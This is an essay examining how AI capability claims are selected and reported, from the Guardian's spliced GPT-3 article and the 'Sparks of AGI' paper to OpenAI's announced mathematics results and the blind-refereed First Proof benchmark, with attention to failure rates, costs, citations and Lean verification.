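An editor who splices several outputs together adds far more than one who only chooses among them. On 8 September 2020 the Guardian published an essay headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" According to The Next Web's *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020), people gave GPT-3 instructions to write about 500 words on why humans have nothing to fear from AI, and also wrote the introduction. Tobitt (2020), in *Guardian opinion editor was 'blown away' by AI-written comment piece*, reports that Liam Porr, a student at Berkeley, generated eight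 articles because the quality of GPT-3's output varied. The editor, Amana Fontanella-Khan, then combined the parts she found most thought-provoking.

If she had printed one of the eight drafts whole, her choice would have added at most 3 bits. If the essay had ten passages and she could take each from any of the eight drafts, there would be 8^10 possible essays, so her choices could add as many as 30 bits, and more if she also changed the order. Replacing a single word with one of a thousand candidates can add about ten more bits.

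Fontanella-Khan told Tobitt that the newspaper edits human writers in the same way, and that the piece was "representative of what the best outputs of GPT-3 can be". Newspapers do edit this way, but GPT-3 never produced that essay, so it wasn't a best output in the sense used here. Models of that period wrote good paragraphs but tended to lose coherence between them. Splicing hides that weakness from readers who want to check for it, because an editor chose which paragraph came next. The Next Web complained that the Guardian had not published the originals. Fontanella-Khan thought running all eight would have been too much, which may be true of a newspaper page, but a website has room for them.

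### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

Few of the people posting GPT-3 transcripts claimed that it was AGI. But in March 2023 a team at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, wrote that one could reasonably view GPT-4 as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran et al., *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, 2023).

In "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", Microsoft researchers tested GPT-4 mainly on tasks they had made up. They didn't know what text OpenAI had trained it on, so they had to assume that the training data included every public benchmark. They also wanted to test a wide range of abilities, including with questions that have no single right answer, and to ask follow-up questions as a psychologist might.

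One task was to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three square and placing the laptop on top of them, followed by the bottle and then the nail. In another task, the team asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams. The version they tested worked only with text, yet its code produced a crude but recognisable unicorn. The team then altered the code, removed the horn and asked GPT-4 to add it back, which it did in the right place. This was a good follow-up because a drawing copied from the web would not have helped the model find the head in the altered code.

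No narrow program would have done both tasks. For most such examples, though, the paper doesn't give the number of attempts, and the people who invented the tasks also judged the answers. The tests for which it does report attempts are more informative. On 100 programming problems published after GPT-4's training data ended, the model solved 38% on the first attempt and 53% within five attempts. Human users of the website where the problems were published averaged about 38%.

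Some of the counted results were poor. When GPT-4 had to answer immediately, it solved only 58 of 100 random problems that involved multiplying two pairs of single-digit numbers and adding the products. With numbers between 20 and 39, its accuracy was 12%. When it was asked to write out the steps, it solved every problem with numbers up to 40. This supports Gwern's view of failures rather well.

The Microsoft researchers attributed the arithmetic mistakes to poor planning, since GPT-4 produced its answer one word at a time and couldn't go back. They also noted that it lacked long-term memory, couldn't learn continually and tended to invent facts. They admitted that their approach was "somewhat subjective and informal".

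Critics took up that admission. Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New York Times that big companies were using the research paper format for publicity. A more specific objection was that the team had tested an early version of GPT-4 that the public never got. OpenAI trained the model further for safety before releasing it, and Bubeck said in a talk that the unicorns got worse during that training. Outsiders therefore couldn't confirm or refute the paper by asking the public model for a unicorn. Marcus also objected that OpenAI had kept the training data secret, so nobody could check how new the supposedly new tasks were.

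### Fluent but unreliable

The claim that these models wrote fluent English held up in more systematic testing. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) describes an experiment in which evaluators judged whether a person or a model had written a text. They were right 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Fluency was therefore no longer a useful sign of anything else, including whether the writer understood the subject.

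Selected samples could also hide GPT-3's unreliability. *Is Open AI Cooking the Books on GPT-3?* (2022) describes asking GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes, and getting four confident answers that contradicted one another. A highlight post could have shown only the most sensible one.

Marcus and Davis were right about this, but the failures they found were weaker evidence about what larger models of the same kind would do. The blogger Scott Alexander made that argument in *My Bet*, saying that greater size fixes the mistakes Marcus publicised. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus sums up the pattern Alexander described, in which a bigger model passes the old tests, critics find slightly harder ones, and the cycle repeats. Alexander's prediction has held up well for the examples in the table above, although a model may also pass an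 old test because the answer has been on the internet for years.

Unlike Kimera's samples, these gave good reason to think that one system could do many different things. They did not support a claim of AGI under OpenAI's definition, because nobody had compared the models with people across most kinds of paid work. The Microsoft paper contained evidence against a claim under ARC Prize's definition. GPT-4 could not carry what it had learned from one conversation into the next, whereas a person can learn a skill one day and still have it the next.

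## OpenAI's solutions to open mathematical problems

Between October 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI repeatedly announced that its models had solved open mathematical problems. Such problems make better tests than short stories or riddles, because there should be no published answer for the model to copy and other people can check a proof. But the company chose which results to announce, and for most of that year it did not say how many problems its models had failed to solve.

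### Erdős problems, old and new

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a website that lists over a thousand of them. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of the unsolved problems. Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found papers in which people had already solved them. His site marked a problem as open if he personally knew of no solution. Weil deleted the post.

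Finding a forgotten paper is useful, but it is a different skill from proving a theorem, and Bloom's list made the two easy to confuse. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes two young enthusiasts who announced on Christmas morning 2025 that GPT-5.2 had solved problem 333. A few hours later they learned that Erdős had settled it in 1977. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had run its Gemini model on 700 problems marked open and found four new solutions and nine old ones that had been forgotten.

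By April 2026, OpenAI had used GPT-5.5 to find a new proof about Ramsey numbers, according to the developers of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Ramsey numbers describe how large a network must be before certain patterns become unavoidable. OpenAI also attempted First Proof, a set of research problems with unpublished solutions.

OpenAI announced a much bigger result on 20 May. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. An unreleased OpenAI model found arrangements with more such pairs than the conjecture allows. It used algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*,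 a leading journal, he would have recommended accepting it "without any hesitation".

Nine mathematicians, including Gowers, commented on the proof in a companion paper, so outsiders could be confident that it was right. But outsiders knew much less about how OpenAI had produced it. Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing at Leiden University, complained that the company had disclosed nothing about its methods, prompts or training data (quoted in New Savanna, 2026).

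### Ten results and an unknown number of failures

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results produced by an internal version of Astra, its next major model. One proved a tighter limit on how densely spheres can fill a space of many dimensions. Another answered a central question in group theory by constructing a group that simpler groups can't approximate in a particular way.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, remarked that OpenAI had not revealed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on and failed to solve. He thought OpenAI had otherwise been reasonably transparent, but he wanted to see the prompts.

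It is unclear whether OpenAI's $2,000 figure covers each problem or all ten. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reproduces OpenAI's wording, which says the tokens needed to solve "these problems" cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison took this to mean under $2,000 for each problem, while Scientific American, in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, took it to mean $2,000 for all ten.

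On either reading, the figure leaves out the failures. OpenAI's announcement, which Human Progress quotes, called the ten "a selection", and the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown confirmed that the company had tried other major problems without success, but he didn't say how many. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on the social network Mastodon, repeated an unconfirmed rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems in all. If the rumour is right and OpenAI spent $2,000 on each problem, each success cost $100,000, which might still be a bargain but is fifty times the price that Willison's readers saw.

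OpenAI also published no comparison with older models. Within a day, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, solved five of the ten problems with Claude Fable, using a generic prompt and no internet access. Gary Marcus mocked OpenAI for having no control group, a fair criticism of anyone who took the ten results as proof that Astra was far ahead of its rivals. But five out of ten overstates Fable's success rate on open problems, because Alpöge knew that an AI had just solved all ten. Without that list, he would have had to try Fable on many problems that neither model could solve.

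Some mathematicians objected to how OpenAI had described the problems. OpenAI originally said in its announcement that no one had made progress on their main result for at least a decade. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University told Scientific American that a crucial argument in the sphere-packing proof came from a 2016 paper he had co-written, and that the AI's paper presented the argument as original. He called this research misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge pointed out that the key step in the group theory result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best with the citations, and he blamed "the big PR machine". OpenAI reworded the claim and promised small updates to the paper.

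Missing citations are unfair to the people who had the ideas, and they lead readers who don't know the earlier papers to overrate the model's originality. Joining two recent ideas is usually easier than making progress where everyone has been stuck for ten years, though it can still take some originality. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the group theory result "creative and at the same time elementary".

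### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

In September OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a newer internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, as well as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts covering 372 problems, and it withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

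This time OpenAI supplied a denominator. It said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, as TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The ratio is

372 ÷ 4,000 = 9.3%

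The 372 include partial progress, so this figure is not the model's solve rate. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of them and special cases of another 27%. They also found that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean.

| What counts as a success | Approximate number | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported progress | 372 | 9.3% |
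| A full solution | 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | 156 | 3.9% |

The three withdrawals hardly change these figures, which depend as much on the choice of problems as on the model. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that an AI agent proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences (8.9%) but solved only 9 of 353 Erdős problems (2.5%). Although 8.9% is almost the same as OpenAI's 9.3%, the similarity doesn't show that the two systems were equally good at mathematics.

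OpenAI's figures vary as well. Leech and colleagues mention a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. Unless the model had got much worse, either the problems or the conditions must have changed. Leech and colleagues also count 90 of the 372 among the 500 most important open problems, according to an AI-generated ranking. If all 500 were on OpenAI's list, the model made progress on 18% of them and about 8% of the rest. Perhaps famous problems have a larger literature to draw on, or OpenAI put more effort into them. It did use a different procedure for one of the most famous results, which concerns the Riemann zeta function.

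Even with a single prompt, an agent has time to try and abandon many approaches. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

The model's roughly 3,600 failures don't make its successes less genuine. Its paper on equations with fractional solutions runs to 62 pages, and nobody gets a correct proof of that length by luck. The failures matter to someone deciding whether to give the model another problem, because if the problem resembles the 4,000, the chance of a full solution is about 1 in 17.

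### What mathematicians asked OpenAI to disclose

OpenAI released the October results after taking advice from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine mathematicians including Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about setting up an advisory board, but they decided to create an independent group instead. One member, Martin Hairer, wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that members receive no payment and have signed nothing that limits their public statements, apart from confidentiality requirements.

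AGMAI surveyed mathematicians, received over 600 replies and published its recommendations in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a week before OpenAI's October release. It first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use, then lists what they should do if they continue. The table compares its main requests with OpenAI's release.

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's response |
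|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Not met; OpenAI says it is important to continue |
| Cite the sources of ideas and write readable papers | Partly met; OpenAI promised better citations and explanations in future |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Not met; OpenAI used its own repository on GitHub and is exploring alternatives |
| Name the model | Not met in the announcement, which calls it "an internal frontier model" |
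| Publish the prompts | Met for ten results |
| Publish summaries of the model's reasoning | Met for ten results |
| Give the time taken and estimated cost | Partly met, with estimates in terms of ChatGPT Pro use |
| Put proofs into Lean or a similar language where possible | Met for 42% of results at first, with more promised |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Met approximately, through the figure of 4,000 |
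| Explain how the company chose the problems | Not met in the announcement |
| Pay for work to help people understand the results | Promised, in the form of workshops, conferences and special programs |

The most serious gaps for judging the model's ability concern the prompts and the choice of problems. OpenAI published prompts for only ten of the results, under 3% of the total. Unless it picked those ten at random, they may be unusually good examples.

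People disagree about whether a mathematician, human or artificial, owes an explanation of how they reached a result. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, the physicist and blogger Peter Woit argued in *A Modest Proposal* (2026) that people who use AI agents should provide one, as experimental scientists describe their apparatus. A commenter called Andrew replied that a computer-checked proof is already more reproducible than most mathematics, and that nobody asks human mathematicians to make their inspiration reproducible.

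Andrew is right about the theorem, which is true regardless of how its prover thought of it. But OpenAI also made an experimental claim about its model. The same proof is strong evidence of what the model can do alone if the prompt was one line long, but much weaker evidence if the prompt contained five pages of hints.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

Someone using Lean writes a theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked. This is much stricter than asking another language model whether an argument looks right. A complete Lean proof would have exposed October's sign error.

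There are a few ways to cheat. The word `sorry` tells Lean to accept a step without proof, and an author can also add a convenient axiom. A technology company's blog post, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, reports that the main files for OpenAI's ten August results contained neither. The harder problem is making sure that the code states the right theorem. Here are two statements that look almost the same:

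```
theorem intended (n : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, p > n ∧ Nat.Prime p
theorem mistaken (n : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, p > n ∨ Nat.Prime p
```

The top line means that for every number n there is a larger prime, so there are infinitely many primes. The bottom line has "or" (∨) where it should have "and" (∧), so it means only that some number is larger than n or is prime, which is true because n + 1 is larger than n. Lean would accept a proof of either line, and only a person who reads the statement will notice the difference.

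Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. The risk of a mismatch varies by result. The statement of the zeta function result leaves little room for a mistake because it is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function.

Once someone has checked the statement, a Lean proof shows that the theorem is true, probably more reliably than a human referee could. It doesn't show whether the theorem is new or who had the ideas. Lean would have accepted the old solutions that GPT-5 found in 2025 as readily as new ones. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a set of open problems for testing AI, had difficulty assigning credit in September 2026. Its *Open Problems* introduced the label "human + AI" for problems that people had solved by actively directing an AI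 and probably couldn't have solved without it.

The most famous proof of 2026 belongs in that category. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. These points determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The ones that matter all lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they lie exactly on its centre line. OpenAI's October result had excluded them from the outer eighth of the strip on each side.

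On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the whole hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs. No person can yet follow the argument. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

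So the hypothesis is true, but Claude did not prove it alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) says that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is an example of the best output of a team that included an expert mathematician. OpenAI's less well-known October results are better evidence of what a model can do without help, at least if the single prompts gave as little guidance as the company implies.

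### General ability or one very strong skill?

The October results came from most areas of mathematics. Counterexamples account for 21% of them, so a program that could only search for counterexamples would not have produced the rest. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the papers contain clever new ideas that people could use in many ways once they understood them. The May result also applied tools from one field to another, the kind of transfer that Kimera claimed for Nigel but never demonstrated.

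It also matters that OpenAI did not build these models only for mathematics. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes the model behind the May result as general-purpose. Such a model can prove theorems and also help with unrelated tasks, such as preparing a tax return.

One argument that the results show a single strong skill is that a computer can check proofs. A developer can have a model attempt millions of proofs, discard the wrong ones automatically and train it on the rest, which few other jobs allow. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, wrote that the October system might be a real step toward AGI or might exploit Lean and artificial training data "with no generality whatsoever". He overstated the uncertainty when he said that nobody knew anything about the failure rate, since OpenAI had disclosed roughly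 how many problems it tried. But he was right that outsiders didn't know how the company had trained the model, and so couldn't tell how far its methods would work outside mathematics.

Some also dispute the originality of these results. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that even the most impressive AI results up to the time of writing applied known techniques. Leech and colleagues note that the zeta function paper describes its own contribution as making two existing methods compatible. I don't put much weight on this objection, because most human mathematicians also spend their careers applying and combining known techniques, and nobody doubts that they have general intelligence.

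The results only slightly support a claim of AGI under OpenAI's definition, because few people prove theorems for a living. A model could solve every open problem in mathematics and still do only a small fraction of economically valuable work. ARC Prize's definition depends on how efficiently the model acquired its skill. The three hours of ChatGPT Pro measure the time spent using that skill, and OpenAI has not said how much data and practice the model needed to acquire it.

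Chess engines show that a task can be hard for people without requiring general ability. But proving theorems draws on a far wider range of ideas than playing chess, so the October results are better evidence of generality than brilliant chess play. They also rule out the suspicion that discredited Nigel, that a few lines of ordinary code could do the same.

Proving more theorems, even famous ones, would add little to the case for AGI, because a model that has already proved hundreds is quite likely to prove another whether or not it can do anything else well. After the August results, Mowshowitz wrote that the consensus was that Astra was not AGI. He agreed, though he considered the opposite view "totally valid". Settling the disagreement would require evidence of the same model doing unfamiliar work in fields where no program can check the answer.

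## First Proof: unpublished problems, independent runs and blind referees

For each proof it announced, OpenAI had picked the problem, run the model and decided what to publish. In a project called First Proof, independent mathematicians do all three. They collect ten problems that researchers have solved but not yet published, run AI systems on them and get experts to mark every answer. The problems are sealed tasks, meaning that nobody publishes them or their solutions until the systems have answered, so a system shouldn't be able to memorise a solution or look it up.

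Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* draws on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao to list what announcements of AI proofs tend to leave out, including the failures, the cost, the amount of human help and how much of the solution was already in the literature. First Proof now reports the first three but has had more trouble with the last.

### An informal trial in February

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten lemmas, minor theorems used to prove a larger result. They kept the solutions encrypted until 14 February. Anyone could enter with any AI system, and participants ran the systems themselves. The organisers neither graded the answers nor checked how much people had helped the systems. *First Proof* (2026), the paper that introduced the lemmas, said there were too few to count as a benchmark.

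The organisers also tried some public models. Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that these models wrote confident proofs of all ten lemmas, but only two were correct. A nearly identical proof of Problem 9 turned out to exist already, and an archived copy of Martin Hairer's website contained a sketch of the proof of Problem 1, though the models still failed that problem.

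OpenAI did better with an unreleased model that was still in training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, initially said that six of its ten attempts had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reduced this to at least five, because OpenAI now believed its attempt at Problem 2 was wrong.

OpenAI described the human supervision as limited. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising, and they asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after experts commented. They also passed text between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts. The model made more attempts as its training continued, solving Problems 9 and 10 first, then Problem 6, and Problem 4 two days later.

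This doesn't imply that people supplied the mathematical ideas, but choosing the best of several proofs takes someone who can recognise a correct one. Suppose a model proves a lemma on one try in four. An expert who picks from four independent tries will have a correct proof 68% of the time, while someone who can't tell the proofs apart will have one only 25% of the time. OpenAI's five successes were the best outputs from an unreported number of attempts, and the company acknowledged that its process was less clean than a controlled evaluation should be.

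### How the second batch worked

The second batch ran from March to June 2026. The organisers kept the same number of problems but changed almost everything else. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

First Proof asked mathematicians for problems that needed an unusual insight and had a proof of at most eight pages, never posted online. Contributors agreed not to work for AI companies between March and September, and not to discuss the problems with any AI system except through a service that kept no data. Each wrote a statement in advance explaining what was new about the proof and how hard it was to find.

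In late April the contributors tried their problems on several leading models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organisers dropped two problems because a model had found published work that made them easy. The models solved none of the remaining ten, so these were probably harder for AI than a typical research lemma. A score of five out of ten therefore doesn't mean a system can prove half the lemmas a mathematician needs.

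An expert then checked each human solution. Between 28 May and 1 June, the organisers ran four systems, with each harness on its own rented cloud machine. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return its solutions, with no further human input. There was no spending limit, but each system had to keep logs so that the organisers could publish the cost.

Three of the systems were harnesses built by university teams. The fourth was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt that was the same for every problem except for the question itself.

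About 30 expert referees then marked the answers, mostly during a two-day meeting at Harvard. The editors replaced the systems' names with those of animals, such as Ocelot and Badger, so the referees didn't know whose work they were reading. Two or three referees read each solution, and the editors combined their recommendations into one of four grades:

- Essentially flawless: any remaining disagreements are about style.
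- Minor revisions: a few errors that someone can readily correct.
- Major revisions: a flaw that would take significant work to repair.
- Reject: the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

The top two grades counted as a pass. When referees were unsure whether a mathematical error was minor, the editors told them to ask whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without checking the correction themselves. A correct and comprehensible solution had to be graded minor revisions or better, even if its writing or citations were bad.

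### Results for each system

| System | Main model | Problems passed | Essentially flawless | Total cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 2 | $3,186 | $531 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 2 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | $1,014 (estimated) | $1,014 |

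UCLA's harness cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT alone and passed exactly the same five problems.

Technical faults affected some of these scores. ProofCouncil returned nothing for Problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept producing errors. The organisers thought it would plausibly have received the top grade, since it did at least as well as ChatGPT on every other problem. ChatGPT's answer to Problem 6, which passed, came from a separate retry. Without retries, ChatGPT would have passed four problems. If ProofCouncil had also been given a retry, it might well have passed seven. The Princeton team reported that timeouts or similar faults had corrupted at least four calls to the model, so Momus's single pass is poor evidence of what Gemini could do.

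Abouzaid and colleagues also count the problems that at least one of the four systems passed, which came to 7 of the 10. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey co-written by developers of the UCLA harness, points out that this combined figure is not a 70% score for any single system.

The combined figure is a best-of-several number, like pass@k with four systems instead of four tries. Achieving it on new problems would require running all four systems, which cost $9,116 here, and then having an expert find the good answers, because only 17 of the 39 submitted solutions passed.

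If the systems had failed independently, the combined score would probably have been higher still. Using each system's pass rate, the chance that at least one passes a given problem would be

1 − (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9) = 91%

The actual figure was 70%, because the systems tended to fail on the same problems. That isn't surprising, since three of them used the same model and some problems were harder than others.

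### Missing steps, borrowed methods and one new proof

The referees often found that a solution explained the routine steps in great detail but barely explained the hard one. Some solutions said that a crucial claim followed from "standard arguments" when it didn't, or cited papers that didn't contain it. On Problem 4, set by Larry Guth of MIT, ChatGPT deduced the answer from a theorem it claimed to quote from one of Guth's earlier papers. The paper contains no such theorem, and the supposed quotation was essentially the statement ChatGPT was meant to prove.

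Problem 2 shows that a sealed task can still be close to published work. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had solved a famous problem about paper Möbius bands, and he set a variant that nobody could answer just by quoting his result. He wrote in advance that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years. All three passing solutions followed his proof. ProofCouncil's solution adapted parts of it line by line, including the terminology and labels, without citing him.

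Adapting a proof to a new setting takes skill, but without Schwartz's statement, a reader might have thought the systems had done the equivalent of years of work rather than a student's exercise.

Problem 5 is the best evidence of originality. The task is to determine whether a version of the equation for heat flow, with random noise and a sharp push at zero, can have more than one long-run statistical equilibrium. Three mathematicians had taken four to five weeks to prove that it can't. ProofCouncil found a different proof for $313 and established a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless.

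ChatGPT also produced a purportedly complete proof of Problem 5, at a cost of $11. The proof misquoted a theorem as holding everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", a technical phrase that allows exceptions, and those exceptions were the whole difficulty. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a non-expert would struggle to spot the mistake. Such a reader would have had two confidently worded proofs of the same true statement, both written with the help of the same model, and no way to tell which was right.

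### Can AI systems mark their own proofs?

Expert referees are expensive and hard to recruit, and language models might be able to replace them. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that already uses models to review proofs. One copy of GPT-5.5 Pro writes a proof and another criticises it. The first copy can also ask a "council" of models for advice. When the critic accepts the proof, a new copy that hasn't seen the earlier discussion reviews it again.

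The fresh critic was useful. On Problem 10, it rejected all seven versions of an incomplete proof that the original critic had accepted. But on Problem 8, the harness accepted a proof that depended on an unsupported claim, and on Problem 3 its critic rejected every version of an answer that the human referees passed.

In one experiment with a later harness, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*) had AI workers judge their own intermediate results. The workers rejected 3 of 831. When a fresh copy of the model re-examined 206 of the results they had accepted, it rejected 20. The researchers didn't choose the 206 entirely at random, so the true error rate could be different, but the workers clearly accepted too many of their own results.

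Jiang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on UCLA's harness, also report that their new system, Ansatz, passed all ten second-batch problems. They ran it themselves in September, three months after First Proof had published the solutions, though with web access turned off. A language model accepted nine of the proofs. Ansatz needed extra time and an intervention by its operators for one of those nine. The tenth pass was for a partial answer to Problem 3. Human referees had also passed ProofCouncil's partial answer to that problem.

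Ansatz may well be better than ProofCouncil, since it used a newer model and its developers disclosed all these conditions. But its ten passes aren't comparable with ProofCouncil's six, because ProofCouncil had one 24-hour run and human referees marked its answers.

Human marking is slow and unpleasant. According to Harvard FAS, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, one of the organisers, said a main finding of the second batch was "how hard it is to check these solutions". The referees received modest research funding, and some of the money for grading came from unrestricted donations by AI companies, including OpenAI. These donations could bias the grading, but anonymous submissions make it difficult for a referee to favour a donor.

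### The third batch

First Proof tested five systems between 2 and 5 October 2026 on ten new problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. Thirty experts again marked anonymous answers, this time giving separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. First Proof (2026) published the results on 14 October.

The correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or better counted as correct. A system that submitted nothing scored zero. The organisers introduced negative scores to discourage the confident nonsense that had wasted so much of the referees' time. If a correct proof scores 1, a worthless one scores −1 and p is the chance that a proof is correct, then

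expected score = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so it pays to submit only if p is above one half.

The table uses the base models listed in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) and the scores given by Jiang and colleagues.

| System | Base models | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
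| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege was the only system to withhold answers. It declined to submit five, and three of its other five were correct.

The first three systems in the table all used Astra, but their scores ranged from 4 to 9. A harness can evidently make a model worse as well as better, so someone who saw only MerLean's score would badly underestimate Astra. For the same reason, First Proof's conclusion that open-weight models (those anyone can download) lag far behind seems premature. It rests on one model, Kimi K3, run in one harness, and Kimi K3 might have scored higher in a better one.

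ProofCouncil passed two more problems than Astra, but its run cost $1,888 and Astra's cost $36. Astra alone passed more problems than any system had in June, and its run cost less than a third as much as the cheapest June run. Some of that improvement could be due to the change of problems. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two batches, because both the problems and the scoring had changed. First Proof's announcement says that ProofCouncil solved two more problems than before, although its official score rose from six to nine. The announcement presumably counts Problem 6 from June as solved.

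Citations had improved since June, but the referees judged them adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

Even with those faults, seven out of ten is an impressive result for a model working alone. But First Proof's problems have short solutions that at least one person has already found, so we can't infer much from the result about how often Astra can solve a problem that nobody has solved. When Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra 68 open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 for each, it solved two (3%). Even a perfect score on First Proof would cover only part of a mathematician's job, because the organisers supply the statements to be proved. They admit that they have no good way of testing whether an AI system can come up with an interesting conjecture.

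### Testing only public models

The main limitation of First Proof's design is that systems may use only publicly available models. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that in June this rule excluded Google's specialised mathematics system Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge mathematician who runs his own informal AI tests, told Castelvecchi that he would have liked the companies' internal models to be included.

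Lauren Williams of Harvard, another of the organisers, defends the rule in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026), saying that a test meant as a public service has to cover models the public can use. The rule also makes the results easier to check, because nobody outside a company can rerun its internal models. First Proof publishes the prompts, code, logs and referee reports, and anyone who doubts Astra's score can repeat its run for about $36, as long as OpenAI keeps the model available.

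Because of the rule, the scores may lag behind the best AI systems. In February OpenAI's internal model probably solved at least five problems, while the public models the organisers tried solved two. The human help accounts for an unknown part of that difference. When testing for the second batch began in late May, OpenAI had just announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, so ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was probably not the company's strongest model for mathematics at the time.

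The delay can be fairly short. An internal version of Astra produced the ten results that OpenAI published on 1 August, and First Proof was testing the public version two months later. But the day after testing ended, OpenAI posted its 722 manuscripts, which were produced by a newer model that First Proof could not have tested.

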